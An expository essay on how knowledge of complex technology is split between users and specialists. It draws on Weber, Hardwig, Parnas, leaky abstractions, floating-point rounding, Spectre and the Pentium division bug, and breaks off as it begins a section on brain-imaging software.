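# How knowledge of complex technology is divided between users and specialists

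## How knowledge of technology is divided

People who use a complex technology usually know how to operate it but know little about how it works. A much smaller number of people, who design, maintain and repair it, understand some part of its workings. The German sociologist Max Weber gave an early description of this division in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), using the example of a streetcar passenger. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea what sets the car in motion. He doesn't need to know, because he can "count" on how the streetcar behaves and plan around that.

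Weber concluded that science and technology had not given individuals more knowledge of the conditions they live under. He said that people in what he called "savage" societies know incomparably more about their tools than a tram passenger knows about the tram. The passenger only believes that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time," that no spirit moves the tram, and that calculation can in principle master everything about it. Weber called this attitude disenchantment. The word "one" allows two very different readings, that the passenger himself could find out or merely that somebody could.

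The passenger is a *user*, someone who works with a technology through its *interface*, meaning the controls, inputs and outputs through which a person interacts with a system. On a tram, the interface is little more than a door, a bell and a timetable. A *specialist* understands the technology below that level and can find or correct faults there, as a fitter can with the motor. The passenger's picture of the tram (it follows the rails and stops at the station) is an *abstraction*, a simplified description that keeps what users need and leaves out the rest. When he boards to catch a train, he shows *reliance*, which is acting on the supposition that something will work. He can rely on the tram without understanding the motor and with hardly a conscious thought, but most philosophers hold that trust requires something more. People take these roles towards a particular technology, so the fitter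 who is a specialist on tram motors is a user of the telephone at home.

### Dividing the work of thinking

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, thought that mental work could be divided like factory work, and for the same reason. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he argued that dividing labour lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each process requires.

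Babbage's main example was a project that Gaspard de Prony ran for the French government to compute logarithmic and trigonometric tables. The tables filled eighteen volumes, and the project employed almost 100 people. The philosopher Joseph Shieber, in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, reproduces Babbage's account of how Prony organised them. The first section chose, for each function, the available formula that many people working at the same time could most easily turn into simple arithmetic. Its members did almost no calculating. The second section had seven or eight competent mathematicians, who put numbers into the formulas, passed the work to the third section, and checked the results without redoing the calculations. The third section's sixty to eighty members added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reported that these people usually made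 fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

Shieber notes that a member of the third section could not see what made the whole process reliable, and was better off for it, since keeping track of the process would have added work and required skills he did not have. Shieber also notes that the expertise belonged to the organisation. The tables were the most accurate anyone had produced, yet most of the people who produced them could not have said what their sums were for. Shieber uses this to challenge the common assumption that a person who learns something from a speaker must be sensitive to signs of whether that speaker is reliable. If an answer is accurate because of how an organisation has arranged its people, then looking closely at the one person who delivers it may not reveal what makes it accurate.

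Shieber goes further and suggests that in some networks there may be nobody who knows which features make them succeed. That may well be so, but Prony's tables are not an example, because somebody designed the process and the second section could test its output.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a similar division in ordinary vocabulary in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one tree was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet by "elm" he meant elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Since nothing in his own head distinguished the two words, he argued that his use of them depended on cooperation with other speakers who can tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and hypothesized that every linguistic community has it for at least some terms.

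Some words, such as "chair", don't need a division of linguistic labor, but Putnam expected more words to need it as science advances. Before chemistry, nobody was an expert on water. Now a few adults can distinguish water from a liquid that superficially resembles it, and everyone else would defer to them in a case of doubt. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, while philosophers had thought of them as tools that one person can use, like a hammer.

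He also used the example of gold to explain when this is efficient. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. The wearers and sellers don't need to know how to test gold if fakes are uncommon and they can easily consult an expert when in doubt. In a market full of fakes with no expert nearby, a buyer would still have the word "gold" but would find it much less useful.

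### Believing for someone else's reasons

Users also hold beliefs about technology that they could not defend from their own knowledge. John Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of his own: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. *Epistemic dependence* means holding a belief based on reasons that someone else has and the believer does not. A driver who accepts a mechanic's diagnosis is epistemically dependent on the mechanic, whereas a tram passenger can rely on the motor without holding any opinion about it.

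Suppose that A has evidence for a claim *p*, and that B has none but has good reasons to believe that A carried out the inquiry *p* requires. Hardwig argued that B then has good reasons to believe *p*. These reasons are odd because they are not evidence for *p* itself, and the case for *p* is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence. A chain of people who each cite the next must end with someone who holds the evidence, or the whole chain supports nothing. Hardwig added in a footnote that if another expert, C, has evidence against *p*, A's evidence counts against C's but B's confidence in A does not.

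B, who depends on A, may not have done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig placed himself in this position on relativity, citing his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus." Weber's "one could learn it" is therefore true of the physics only in the sense that somebody could learn it. Hardwig possibly could not, and nobody could learn everything an ordinary person has beliefs about.

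Hardwig argued that beliefs taken from experts are rational because the alternative is absurd. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person can check. If beliefs taken from experts were irrational, each member of a culture would become less rational as the culture learned more. He also rejected the ideal, which he traced to Kant, that a responsible person thinks for himself. Someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Hardwig conceded that experts disagree, that laymen sometimes fall for frauds, and that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying. But he denied that the remedy is for laymen to judge the matter for themselves.

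Some philosophers dispute this, and Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman review the debate in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. Adler, Fricker and Goldman, philosophers who work on testimony, have each answered that the listener normally does have indirect evidence, such as several people confirming the same report, the informant seeming sincere and competent, or the expert having a record of correct predictions. If so, nobody needs to trust blindly. Miller has defended Hardwig with a pair of cases. A scientist believes a colleague whose data are sound and, on another occasion, a colleague whose data are defective, with exactly the same evidence of trustworthiness both times. He gains knowledge only in the first case. Since nothing on his side differs, Miller concludes that the evidence that justifies his belief must lie with the colleague.

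A critic could still say that the scientist is equally justified both times and is just unlucky the second time. This disagreement matters little for users of technology, because both sides agree that someone else has the direct evidence. Hardwig remarked that most of his conclusions require only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

### What no human could follow

Hardwig's layman can at least suppose that someone else has looked at the evidence. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, described processes for which the layman cannot suppose even that. He defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The relevant elements are, roughly,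 the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Which steps those are depends on the kind of process and sometimes on the reader. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count as relevant.

A tram is opaque to its passenger in the first, weaker sense, because he could understand it better by taking a course in electrical engineering. Humphreys reserved the stronger sense for cases like computer simulation, where the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He distinguished this from the division of work among scientists, where no one person understands the whole process either, but for a different reason. People did every addition in Prony's project, whereas a computer does the calculations in a simulation.

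The definition is stricter than Humphreys's argument for applying it. It requires impossibility "given the nature of" a person, but speed and complexity show only what people cannot do in practice. A patient person could presumably check any single step. Humphreys also granted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations in question, so it depends on the method used to get an answer, and another method may be found.

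Even with a complete record of the steps, someone might not understand what they add up to. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would ever recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

### Specialists are users too

Even specialists do not fully know how a complex technology works. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, wrote in his 1994 book *Designing Engineers* about a conference where a sociologist announced that fewer than 20 percent of people knew how their telephone works. Bucciarelli worried about whether he was one of them. He could imagine a diaphragm driving a coil back and forth in a magnetic field. But he questioned whether the speaker knew how the network routes a long-distance call, how the algorithms suppress echo,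 how rival companies share the same lines, or what the repair crew does at the top of the pole. He ended by asking whether anyone knows how their telephone works. The survey figure means little without specifying which of these things a person must understand to count as knowing.

Bucciarelli's passage came up again in February 2026 in *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a post by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein on the blog Surfing Complexity. Hochstein applied the same question to software engineering. Programmers in job interviews often have to explain what happens when someone types an address into a web browser, and they can answer at the level of network protocols, the operating system, the radio signal or the transistors. Nobody has mastered all of these levels. A former colleague of Hochstein's at Netflix used to ask candidates deeper and deeper questions until they could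 no longer answer, to see whether they would admit it or bluff.

One reader replied with a story from 1977, when he was on a team building an all-digital telephone switch. The team expected to wrap a century of analogue telephony in a few clean layers of software, and failed. Their employer lent them George, a veteran telephone engineer, and programmers came to his office all day to ask what some old piece of equipment would do next. Sometimes he had to look it up in his binders. The programmers were specialists compared with the switch's callers, but they depended on George's knowledge of the old equipment as users depend on a specialist.

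In *Trust and Complex Technology* (Cyborgology, 2011), which draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, PJ Rey wrote that no single engineer can now be expected to understand all the systems of a modern plane. Rey guessed that a team that did understand them all would be too large to fit inside the plane.

Hardwig had a better documented case, a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that measured short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five geographic groups to examine more than two million pictures, from which they isolated 47 relevant events. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could make the revisions to theory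 that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Hardwig commented that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the layman's role within his own field.

Hardwig reduced such cases to a small network. A knows one thing and B knows another. C takes A's result on trust and draws a consequence from it. D combines C's conclusion with B's result and derives *p*, and E learns *p* from D. No one in the network holds all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig left the reader to choose between two descriptions of the situation. Either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or only the community of five knows it. Whichever is right, most people in the network use somebody else's work, and they differ in which part they can vouch for.

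Hochstein raised this because of an argument about software that AI systems write. He discussed Bucciarelli alongside three well-known people in the software business, and paraphrased them. Simon Wardley considers it dangerous to build things without understanding the underlying mechanism. Adam Jacob thinks that AI has permanently changed how programmers work, and that the benefits exceed the risks. Bruce Perens was not explicitly answering either of them, but Hochstein took his point to be that what Wardley fears has in a sense already happened, since many programmers fundamentally misunderstand processors and operating systems. Hochstein thought that each of them was right. He wrote that AI would make matters worse, but that people had been in this situation for a long time.

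The best reply to Hochstein is a comment that another reader attributes to Wardley. The commenter argues that an executive who never reads code has delegated attention, while senior developers who review juniors' work and managers who once wrote code still provide the comprehension. A programmer who accepts code from a language model (an AI system that generates text) may be delegating comprehension as well, which leaves no one further down to ask. The commenter offers no measurements, and he admits that organisations already struggle to recover an understanding of their old software, though he maintains that they can and do. Still, he identifies a question that Hochstein's "nobody knows the whole" leaves out, which is whether each part has someone who understands it. That can be true of a telephone network even if no one understands all of it, and George's visitors could get their answers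 only because George was there.

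## How an abstraction hides complexity, and where it fails

The programmers who kept visiting George's office had tried to hide old telephone equipment behind layers of software. Programmers build nearly all large software by hiding one part from another, and computer scientists can explain fairly exactly when this works. Their explanation began with the practical question of how to divide a program among the people writing it.

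### Information hiding

By the early 1970s, programmers already divided large programs into modules, parts that different people could write separately. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, remarked that writers on the subject usually gave no rule for where to divide a program. He compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to produce every "circular shift" of the line, then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the title "pumps need oil" it also makes "need oil pumps" and "oil pumps need", so a reader can find the title under any of its words.

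Parnas thought most programmers would give each step its own module. One module reads the lines into memory, the next makes the shifts, and others sort and print them, all working directly on shared tables. In his alternative, a separate module stores the lines. When another module needs the third character of the second word of line 40, it calls the storage module and gets back only the character, not its location in memory. Parnas then listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change, and worked out which modules they would have to rewrite.

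| Decision that changes | One module for each step | One module for each hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each word of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index to the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular shift, alphabetizing and output | Circular shifter |
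| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Hard to confine, because output expects a finished list | Alphabetizer |

Parnas concluded that designers should start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then hide each one in its own module. He called this *information hiding*. The users of a module are other programmers, who only have to agree with its author on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs. They can therefore start work early, and the author can later change the module's internals without affecting their work. Parnas pointed out that the two versions of the index program might be identical once assembled, even though they divided responsibility differently and so required each programmer to know different things.

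This is thin evidence, because a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas admitted that it was his subjective judgment that the second design was easier to understand. He warned that the second design could run much more slowly, because its modules call each other constantly, unless a special tool merged them. He also found that he had mistakenly specified the order in which the circular shifter produced its shifts. No other module needed that order, and fixing it ruled out a version that produced the shifts already sorted. A designer can't easily remove an unnecessary detail from an interface, since users may have come to depend on it.

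### Hiding is not neglecting

Philosophers since Locke have mostly described abstraction as leaving things out, as when someone forms the general idea of water by ignoring what is peculiar to a particular lake or tap. Colburn and Shute (2007), in *Abstraction in Computer Science*, agreed that mathematicians work like this, and called it *information neglect*. A geometer proving a theorem about right triangles can ignore their colour because it has no effect on whether the theorem is true.

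Colburn and Shute argued that the details a programmer ignores are inessential to a program's design but essential to running it. For example, a garbage collector finds memory that a program has finished with and makes it available again. The programmer can ignore this process when writing the program, but the program may run out of memory if the process stops. Internet software hides details in layers. A program passes a message to the layer below, which breaks it into blocks, and lower layers choose a route and turn the bits into electrical, optical or radio signals. Each layer adds its own header to the data, and the matching layer at the other end removes it. Colburn and Shute observed that many programmers can write software that queries a distant database, but very few understand everything that happens when it runs.

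The two disciplines overlap, and Colburn and Shute said that they were not trying to draw a boundary between them. But their distinction explains why technological abstractions can fail when mathematical ones don't. The details a geometer neglects have no bearing on the proof, but the machinery a programmer hides is still running and can break down, like the motor under a tram passenger's feet.

### Levels of abstraction

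Calling a description "simplified" doesn't specify which features it keeps. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposes definitions that require anyone describing a system to specify them. An *observable* is a variable with a stated set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. If Peter records people's heights in feet and Ann records them in metres, they may use the same variable with the same possible values, but their observables differ because the units do. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster's level includes acidity and colour, while a buyer's includes price and supplier. Which one is correct depends on the purpose of the description.

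Not every combination of values can occur. Each of the four traffic lights at a crossing can be green, but if they work properly, they are never all green at once. Floridi calls the condition that picks out the possible combinations the system's *behaviour* at that level. A *gradient of abstractions* is a finite set of levels, each with its behaviour, and relations that connect the observables of different levels. These relations must be consistent, which means that any combination possible at a more detailed level must satisfy the coarser level's constraints when they are translated into the detailed level's observables.

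A driver needs only one observable for a traffic light, its colour, which can be red, amber or green. The engineer who builds the light needs its wavelength. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so the engineer's description refines the driver's. Floridi calls a set of levels of description related in this way a *nested* gradient. In a *disjoint* gradient, the levels have no observables in common, as with descriptions of a house's telephone system and its plumbing. The values a driver needs also depend on location. British drivers need a fourth, because their lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle.

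Floridi also imagined someone watching chess who can see only which file (the column running from one player to the other) each piece stands on. When a rook moves along its file, it appears to stay still. Whether a move captures anything seems random, although chess involves no chance. A second observer who sees only the ranks (the rows) is equally baffled, but someone who combined the two observers' records could reconstruct the whole game. Users of a faulty machine are often in the position of the first observer. The machine seems to behave arbitrarily because the causes lie in variables that the users' level of abstraction leaves out.

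### When the simplified picture is right

Computer scientists have a formal test for whether a user can safely reason with a simplified picture. Let *c* be the concrete state of a machine, meaning the full contents of its memory and anything else that affects what it does next. A map α takes each concrete state to the abstract state that the user has in mind, and it usually takes many concrete states to the same abstract one. Let *f* be the step that the machine really performs and *g* the step that the user imagines. The abstraction holds at *c* if

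α(*f*(*c*)) = *g*(α(*c*)).

A user can let the machine run and then describe the result, or describe the starting state and work out the next one in their head. If the two descriptions always agree, the user never needs to look inside the machine.

*Functional Semantics of Modules* (Gannon, Hamlet and Mills, 1984) uses this condition to define when a program module is correct. In one of its examples, a module stores a fraction as a pair of integers and raises it to a power. To square 2/3, the machine squares both numbers in the pair (2, 3) and gets (4, 9), which stands for 4/9. A user who squares 2/3 on paper also gets 4/9. The paper proves that if every operation in a module satisfies the condition, so does any sequence of those operations. This makes the condition useful, because a programmer can then reason through a thousand steps without checking any of them against the machine.

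The proof treats the machine's integers as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. They acknowledged that this ignores overflow, which they left out because it would have complicated the proofs. Their proof that one abstraction is safe therefore relies on a lower-level abstraction that isn't always safe. On a computer whose largest integer is 32,767, for example, squaring 200/1 requires the number 40,000, so the equation fails.

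Physical equipment also can't be expected to agree exactly with a theory. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) uses the same diagram for physical systems and the theories that describe them, but requires only that the predicted and observed results differ by less than a tolerance ε. How small ε must be depends on the purpose. A student measuring a well-understood device for an assignment can accept a larger difference than a team that thinks it has found the Higgs boson. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) still defines a faithful representation this way, and neural network researchers use a related condition to test explanations of what a network computes.

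An abstraction can therefore leak in two ways. The equation may fail for some state, so that the user gets a result that should be impossible according to their picture of the system. The user may also care about something that α discards, such as how long the step took or how much power it used, even though the equation holds.

### Why 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3

Anyone can see computer arithmetic fail by typing 0.1 + 0.2 in Python, a widely used programming language. The result is 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. Most other languages use the same arithmetic.

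The number 0.1 has no finite binary form, so binary floating-point cannot store it exactly. A number has a finite binary form only if it equals a whole number *n* divided by a power of two. If 1/10 were equal to *n*/2ᵏ, then 2ᵏ would equal 10*n*, and 5 would divide a power of two, which is impossible. Exploring Binary's *Why 0.1 Does Not Exist In Floating-Point* shows the same thing by long division. When 1 is divided by 1010 (ten in binary), the same remainder keeps recurring, so the digits 0.000110011001100… never end.

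A computer has to stop somewhere. Standard double precision, the usual format for such numbers, keeps 53 significant binary digits and rounds to the nearest number available. Near 0.1, the available numbers are the multiples of 1/2⁵⁶. One tenth of 2⁵⁶ is 7,205,759,403,792,793.6, so the computer rounds up to a whole number ending in 794. Halving the top and bottom of the resulting fraction gives the value in Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a page of the language's documentation:

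0.1 becomes 3,602,879,701,896,397 / 2⁵⁵

This is too large by about 6 parts in 10¹⁷. The stored value of 0.2 is exactly twice as big:

0.2 becomes 7,205,759,403,792,794 / 2⁵⁵

The exact sum of these two fractions is 10,808,639,105,689,191 / 2⁵⁵. But between 1/4 and 1/2 the available numbers are further apart, at multiples of 1/2⁵⁴, and half of that numerator is 5,404,319,552,844,595.5. The sum falls exactly halfway between two available numbers. The standard's default rule for a tie is to take the even one:

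0.1 + 0.2 becomes 5,404,319,552,844,596 / 2⁵⁴

When a user types 0.3 directly, the computer multiplies out 0.3 × 2⁵⁴, which is 5,404,319,552,844,595.2, and rounds down:

0.3 becomes 5,404,319,552,844,595 / 2⁵⁴

The two results are adjacent stored fractions, 1/2⁵⁴ apart, so a test for equality returns false. In the notation above, *c* is the pair of stored fractions and α maps each fraction to the decimal that the screen displays. The user's step *g* adds 0.1 and 0.2 to get 0.3, but the machine's step *f* produces a fraction that α maps to 0.30000000000000004.

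Many sums come out right. The stored values of 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 1/2 + 1/2⁵⁵, and since the available numbers just above 1/2 are 1/2⁵³ apart, the computer rounds this to exactly 0.5. A user who tried a few such sums might wrongly conclude that the computer does decimal arithmetic, and the display makes this mistake more likely. Python once showed the stored value of 0.1 as 0.10000000000000001, but since version 3.1 it has usually shown the shortest decimal that is stored as the same fraction, which is 0.1. The binary fraction is the same as before, but the new display is more convenient and hides it better.

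Python's documentation correctly says that this is not a bug in Python or in the user's program. The hardware is doing what its designers specified, and the user misunderstands how it works. Programmers usually check whether two numbers are within a small tolerance of each other instead of exactly equal, as Horsman and her colleagues do. A tolerance works for one sum, but Gannon's theorem about sequences requires exact equality at each step, and small differences can add up. Adding ten 0.1s one at a time gives 0.9999999999999999, and in 1991 an accumulated error in counting tenths of a second made a Patriot missile battery miss its target.

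### The law of leaky abstractions

Programmers call such failures leaks, after Joel Spolsky's 2002 blog essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*. His main example was TCP, the protocol that web pages and email relied on. TCP sends data through a lower-level protocol, IP, which may lose blocks of data, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP software checks what has arrived, resends missing blocks and puts everything in order, so a program using it can treat the connection as reliable.

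TCP, the protocol that makes delivery over an unreliable network look reliable, works only if some of the blocks of data get through. Spolsky wrote that if the network cable is severed, the message doesn't arrive at all, and if an overloaded piece of equipment drops many of the blocks, the whole message arrives, but very slowly. He drew a general law from such cases: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

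Several of his other examples are about speed. A program may take far longer to work through a large table of numbers column by column than row by row, because of how the computer moves data in and out of memory. In SQL, a language for querying databases, the programmer describes the data they want and leaves the method to the software, but some queries run thousands of times slower than logically equivalent ones. On some systems, a query for records where a=b and b=c runs much faster if the programmer also specifies a=c, even though that follows from the other two conditions. The answers are identical, so in the terms used above, α(*f*(*c*)) equals *g*(α(*c*)). The leak is in the running time, which α discards.

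Spolsky was mostly worried about training. He concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." A newcomer can get a long way with tools that write code automatically, but when a tool's abstraction leaks, someone who never learned what it hides can't tell what went wrong. For his first internship at Microsoft, Spolsky had needed one thin book on the language C. By 2002 he needed eleven more languages and tools, as well as what was in the book.

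### How often do abstractions leak?

Other programmers objected that the law is too sweeping or too vague. A reply in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls it "overly dogmatic" and offers the counterexample of software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which gives the same results however the hardware multiplies. A writer on HackerNoon pointed out that the law is hard to disprove, because its defenders can dismiss any abstraction that doesn't leak as trivial and because the phrase "to some degree" is so broad. The software company 8th Light argued in *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* that programmers can completely trust some abstractions to do what they need.

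Specifying what the user needs from an abstraction settles much of the dispute over whether it leaks. Software that multiplies very large numbers doesn't leak for someone who needs only the right product, provided that the machine has enough memory. It does leak for someone who needs the product within a millisecond, because the time depends on the hardware and the size of the numbers. Spolsky's law, that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, is plausible if every physical effect of a computation counts as part of what the user gets, but too strong if only the results count.

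Compilers and processors are the best evidence against the strong reading. A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions for the processor. Both contain faults, but these so rarely affect results that most programmers never look below the language they write in. When a program gives a wrong answer, they are usually right to suspect their own code first. (The rounding of 0.1 is not a fault, since the arithmetic standard specifies it.) A programmer who insisted on learning to check a compiler's output before relying on it would spend years preparing for a problem they might never have.

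Spolsky's conclusion about learning therefore needs a limit. How much a user should learn depends on how often the abstraction leaks, how much harm a leak does and whether someone else can deal with it. He mentions drivers, who have wipers and headlights but still have to slow down in heavy rain. They must learn about skidding themselves, because nobody can help them in the seconds when the car skids. A programmer who hits a compiler fault can usually report it and wait for someone who understands the compiler to fix it, so not every user needs that knowledge.

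### Correct results that gave away secrets

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in processors, a layer that most programmers considered settled. Both came from a technique for saving time. A fast processor would often have to wait, for example for a value from memory that determines which instructions come next, so it predicts which instructions it will need and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. Designers guarantee that a program will get the same results as if the processor had never carried out the wrong instructions.

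They did not guarantee that the discarded work would leave no trace. During that work, the processor may copy data from main memory into a cache, a small and much faster memory, and the copy stays there after the results are discarded. Reading from the cache takes measurably less time than reading from main memory, so a program with a precise enough clock can find out what is in the cache.

Suppose an attacker wants a secret number between 0 and 255. The attacker sets aside 256 places in memory and makes sure none of them is in the cache. The attacker then gets the processor to run ahead, read the secret and use it to choose which of the 256 places to read. If the secret is 83, the processor reads place 83. It then discards the result, as its designers intended, and no program receives the secret as a value. But when the attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, the read from place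 83 is faster because that place is now in the cache. By repeating this, the attacker can copy a password or an encryption key piece by piece. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, while Spectre could make another program expose its own data.

Throughout such an attack α(*f*(*c*)) equals *g*(α(*c*)), because the description of the processor that programmers use includes the results of instructions but leaves out the cache and the clock. Parnas had designed his alphabetizer so that no user could tell from its answers when the sorting was done, though a user who timed it might well have been able to. Leaving out timing was harmless in an indexing program, but it mattered a great deal in a processor shared by several people's programs. Makers had been selling processors that ran ahead in this way since the 1990s, and a user who checked every result would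 have found nothing wrong.

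## How specialists find faults that users cannot see

Spectre was hard to exploit, and programs still produced correct results. Most faults are more ordinary and occasionally make a program crash or give a wrong answer. Users often notice, but many faults occur too rarely for any single user to see a pattern, and others produce wrong answers that look exactly like right ones.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

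Suppose a fault in a popular program occurs once in every 10 million hours of use. Someone who uses the program for 2,000 hours a year has a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering the fault in that year, and less than a 1 in 100 chance over a forty-year career. But if 50 million people use the program that much, their combined use is 100 billion hours a year, and they encounter the fault about 10,000 times.

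If a program has 50 million users and a random fault gives about 10,000 of them a wrong figure each year, only about one user will meet the fault twice in the same year. The others affected try again, get the right figure, and blame themselves or forget about it. If one in a thousand reports the problem, the maker receives ten reports a year, among thousands about other things. Even a careful user can't work out what went wrong from one odd result, but somebody who collects all ten reports might notice that they have something in common, and somebody who can look inside the program might then find a single cause.

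Many real faults are rarer than this one. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often each known fault in nine of the company's software products caused a problem. About a third of the faults in each product were so rare that a single installation would encounter a given one about once in 5,000 years of running. Fewer than 3 in 100 appeared as often as once in five years. IBM could know about the rare faults only because it had very many customers and heard from them.

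Adams asked whether customers should install corrections for faults they had not yet met. For most faults found after the code had been used for hundreds of months, he thought a typical customer should wait until the fault caused trouble. A fault that appears every year or two causes thousands of times as many problems as one that appears every 5,000 years, so a few frequent faults account for most of the trouble. A correction can also contain a mistake. Pooling reports therefore doesn't make every rare fault worth fixing for everybody, but it can help show whether a fault is rare for everybody, which people disagreed about in the case of one famous fault.

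### One division in nine billion

In 1994 people who did arithmetic on a personal computer assumed that the processor divided correctly, apart from rounding the last digit as the arithmetic standard requires. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was relying on this to sum the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 29 and 31. He was using half a dozen computers, and in March he added one with Intel's new Pentium processor.

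In June Nicely noticed that several quantities he was computing were inconsistent. According to an article that the mathematician Cleve Moler wrote soon afterwards, reprinted in MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, Nicely suspected his own programs first, then the compiler and the operating system, then the bus and the motherboard, and finally the processor. He did find a fault in his compiler and, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, thought for a while that it explained the discrepancy. By late October he had narrowed the problem down to a single division, 1/824,633,702,441. Three Pentium machines got the result wrong from the ninth significant digit on, while his older computers got it right.

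Intel's own tests had already found the Pentium flaw in May, as *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts, but the company had judged it trivial and quietly changed the design of later chips. Intel's support line could not give Nicely an answer, so on 30 October he wrote to other people who had access to Pentiums, and one of them posted his message online. Terje Mathisen in Oslo confirmed the error and wrote a short test program. Andreas Kaiser in Germany then posted about two dozen numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong.

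Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed arithmetic circuits for another company, saw a pattern in two dozen wrong reciprocals that one alone would not have shown. Most were reciprocals of numbers slightly less than three times a power of two. From the details, he worked out which division method Intel's designers had used and where it must be going wrong.

In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer has to be exactly right before you go on to the next. The Pentium's method, known as SRT, allows negative digits, so the next digit can correct one that is slightly too big. For example, 29 can be written with 3 in the tens place and −1 in the units. The Pentium works in base 4 and picks each digit, from −2 to 2, by looking up the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, an error too large for later digits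 to correct. Because of the way the chip stores remainders, a division reaches these entries only after several unlikely steps in a row, which happens in about one random division in 9 billion.

Coe's model also predicted errors much bigger than Nicely's. The worst he found was in 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The answer is 1.33382044..., but according to his model a Pentium would give 1.33373906..., which is wrong from the fifth digit on. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer store and tried the division on a demonstration machine, which gave the wrong answer he had predicted.

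Coe, Mathisen, Moler and Peter Tang of Argonne Laboratory then worked with Intel's engineers on a software workaround for the flaw. Before each division, their program checks the leading bits of the divisor. Eight of these bits sort divisors into 256 intervals, only five of which contain divisors that can trigger the flaw. If the divisor is in one of those five, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves their ratio unchanged but moves the divisor to a safe interval. Intel corrected the chip by putting 2 in every unused entry of the table, which also simplified the table's circuit by about a third. Replacing the faulty chips cost the company $475 million.

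Intel said that a faulty script had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this with evidence from the chip itself, since its transistors, seen under a microscope, show exactly what the table contained. Sixteen entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and they lay along a boundary that Intel seems to have calculated wrongly. Coe had correctly identified the bad entries within weeks, but a convincing explanation of why they were bad took another thirty years and some tedious work with a microscope.

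People also disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 random divisions a day. An editorial in the trade journal Microprocessor Report, *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, pointed out that among 270,000 such users, ten would meet the flaw every year. IBM, which had a competing processor, calculated that 100,000 customers doing 15 minutes of calculations a day would together get 4,000 wrong answers a day, or one per customer every 25 days. The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* describes a study by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt. He found that each company's estimate could have been right for some users, since the error rate ranged from one in 40 billion operations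 on perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable applications.

*Intel's $475 million error* mostly sides with Intel, because IBM's numbers look contrived to trigger the flaw and Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed it in real work. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the error was usually in the ninth or tenth digit, where a spreadsheet user would probably not have noticed it.

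### Brain scans with nothing to find

The Pentium's flaw was hard to notice because it rarely caused errors. A fault in brain-imaging software went unnoticed for years even though, with some settings, it caused errors more than half the time.

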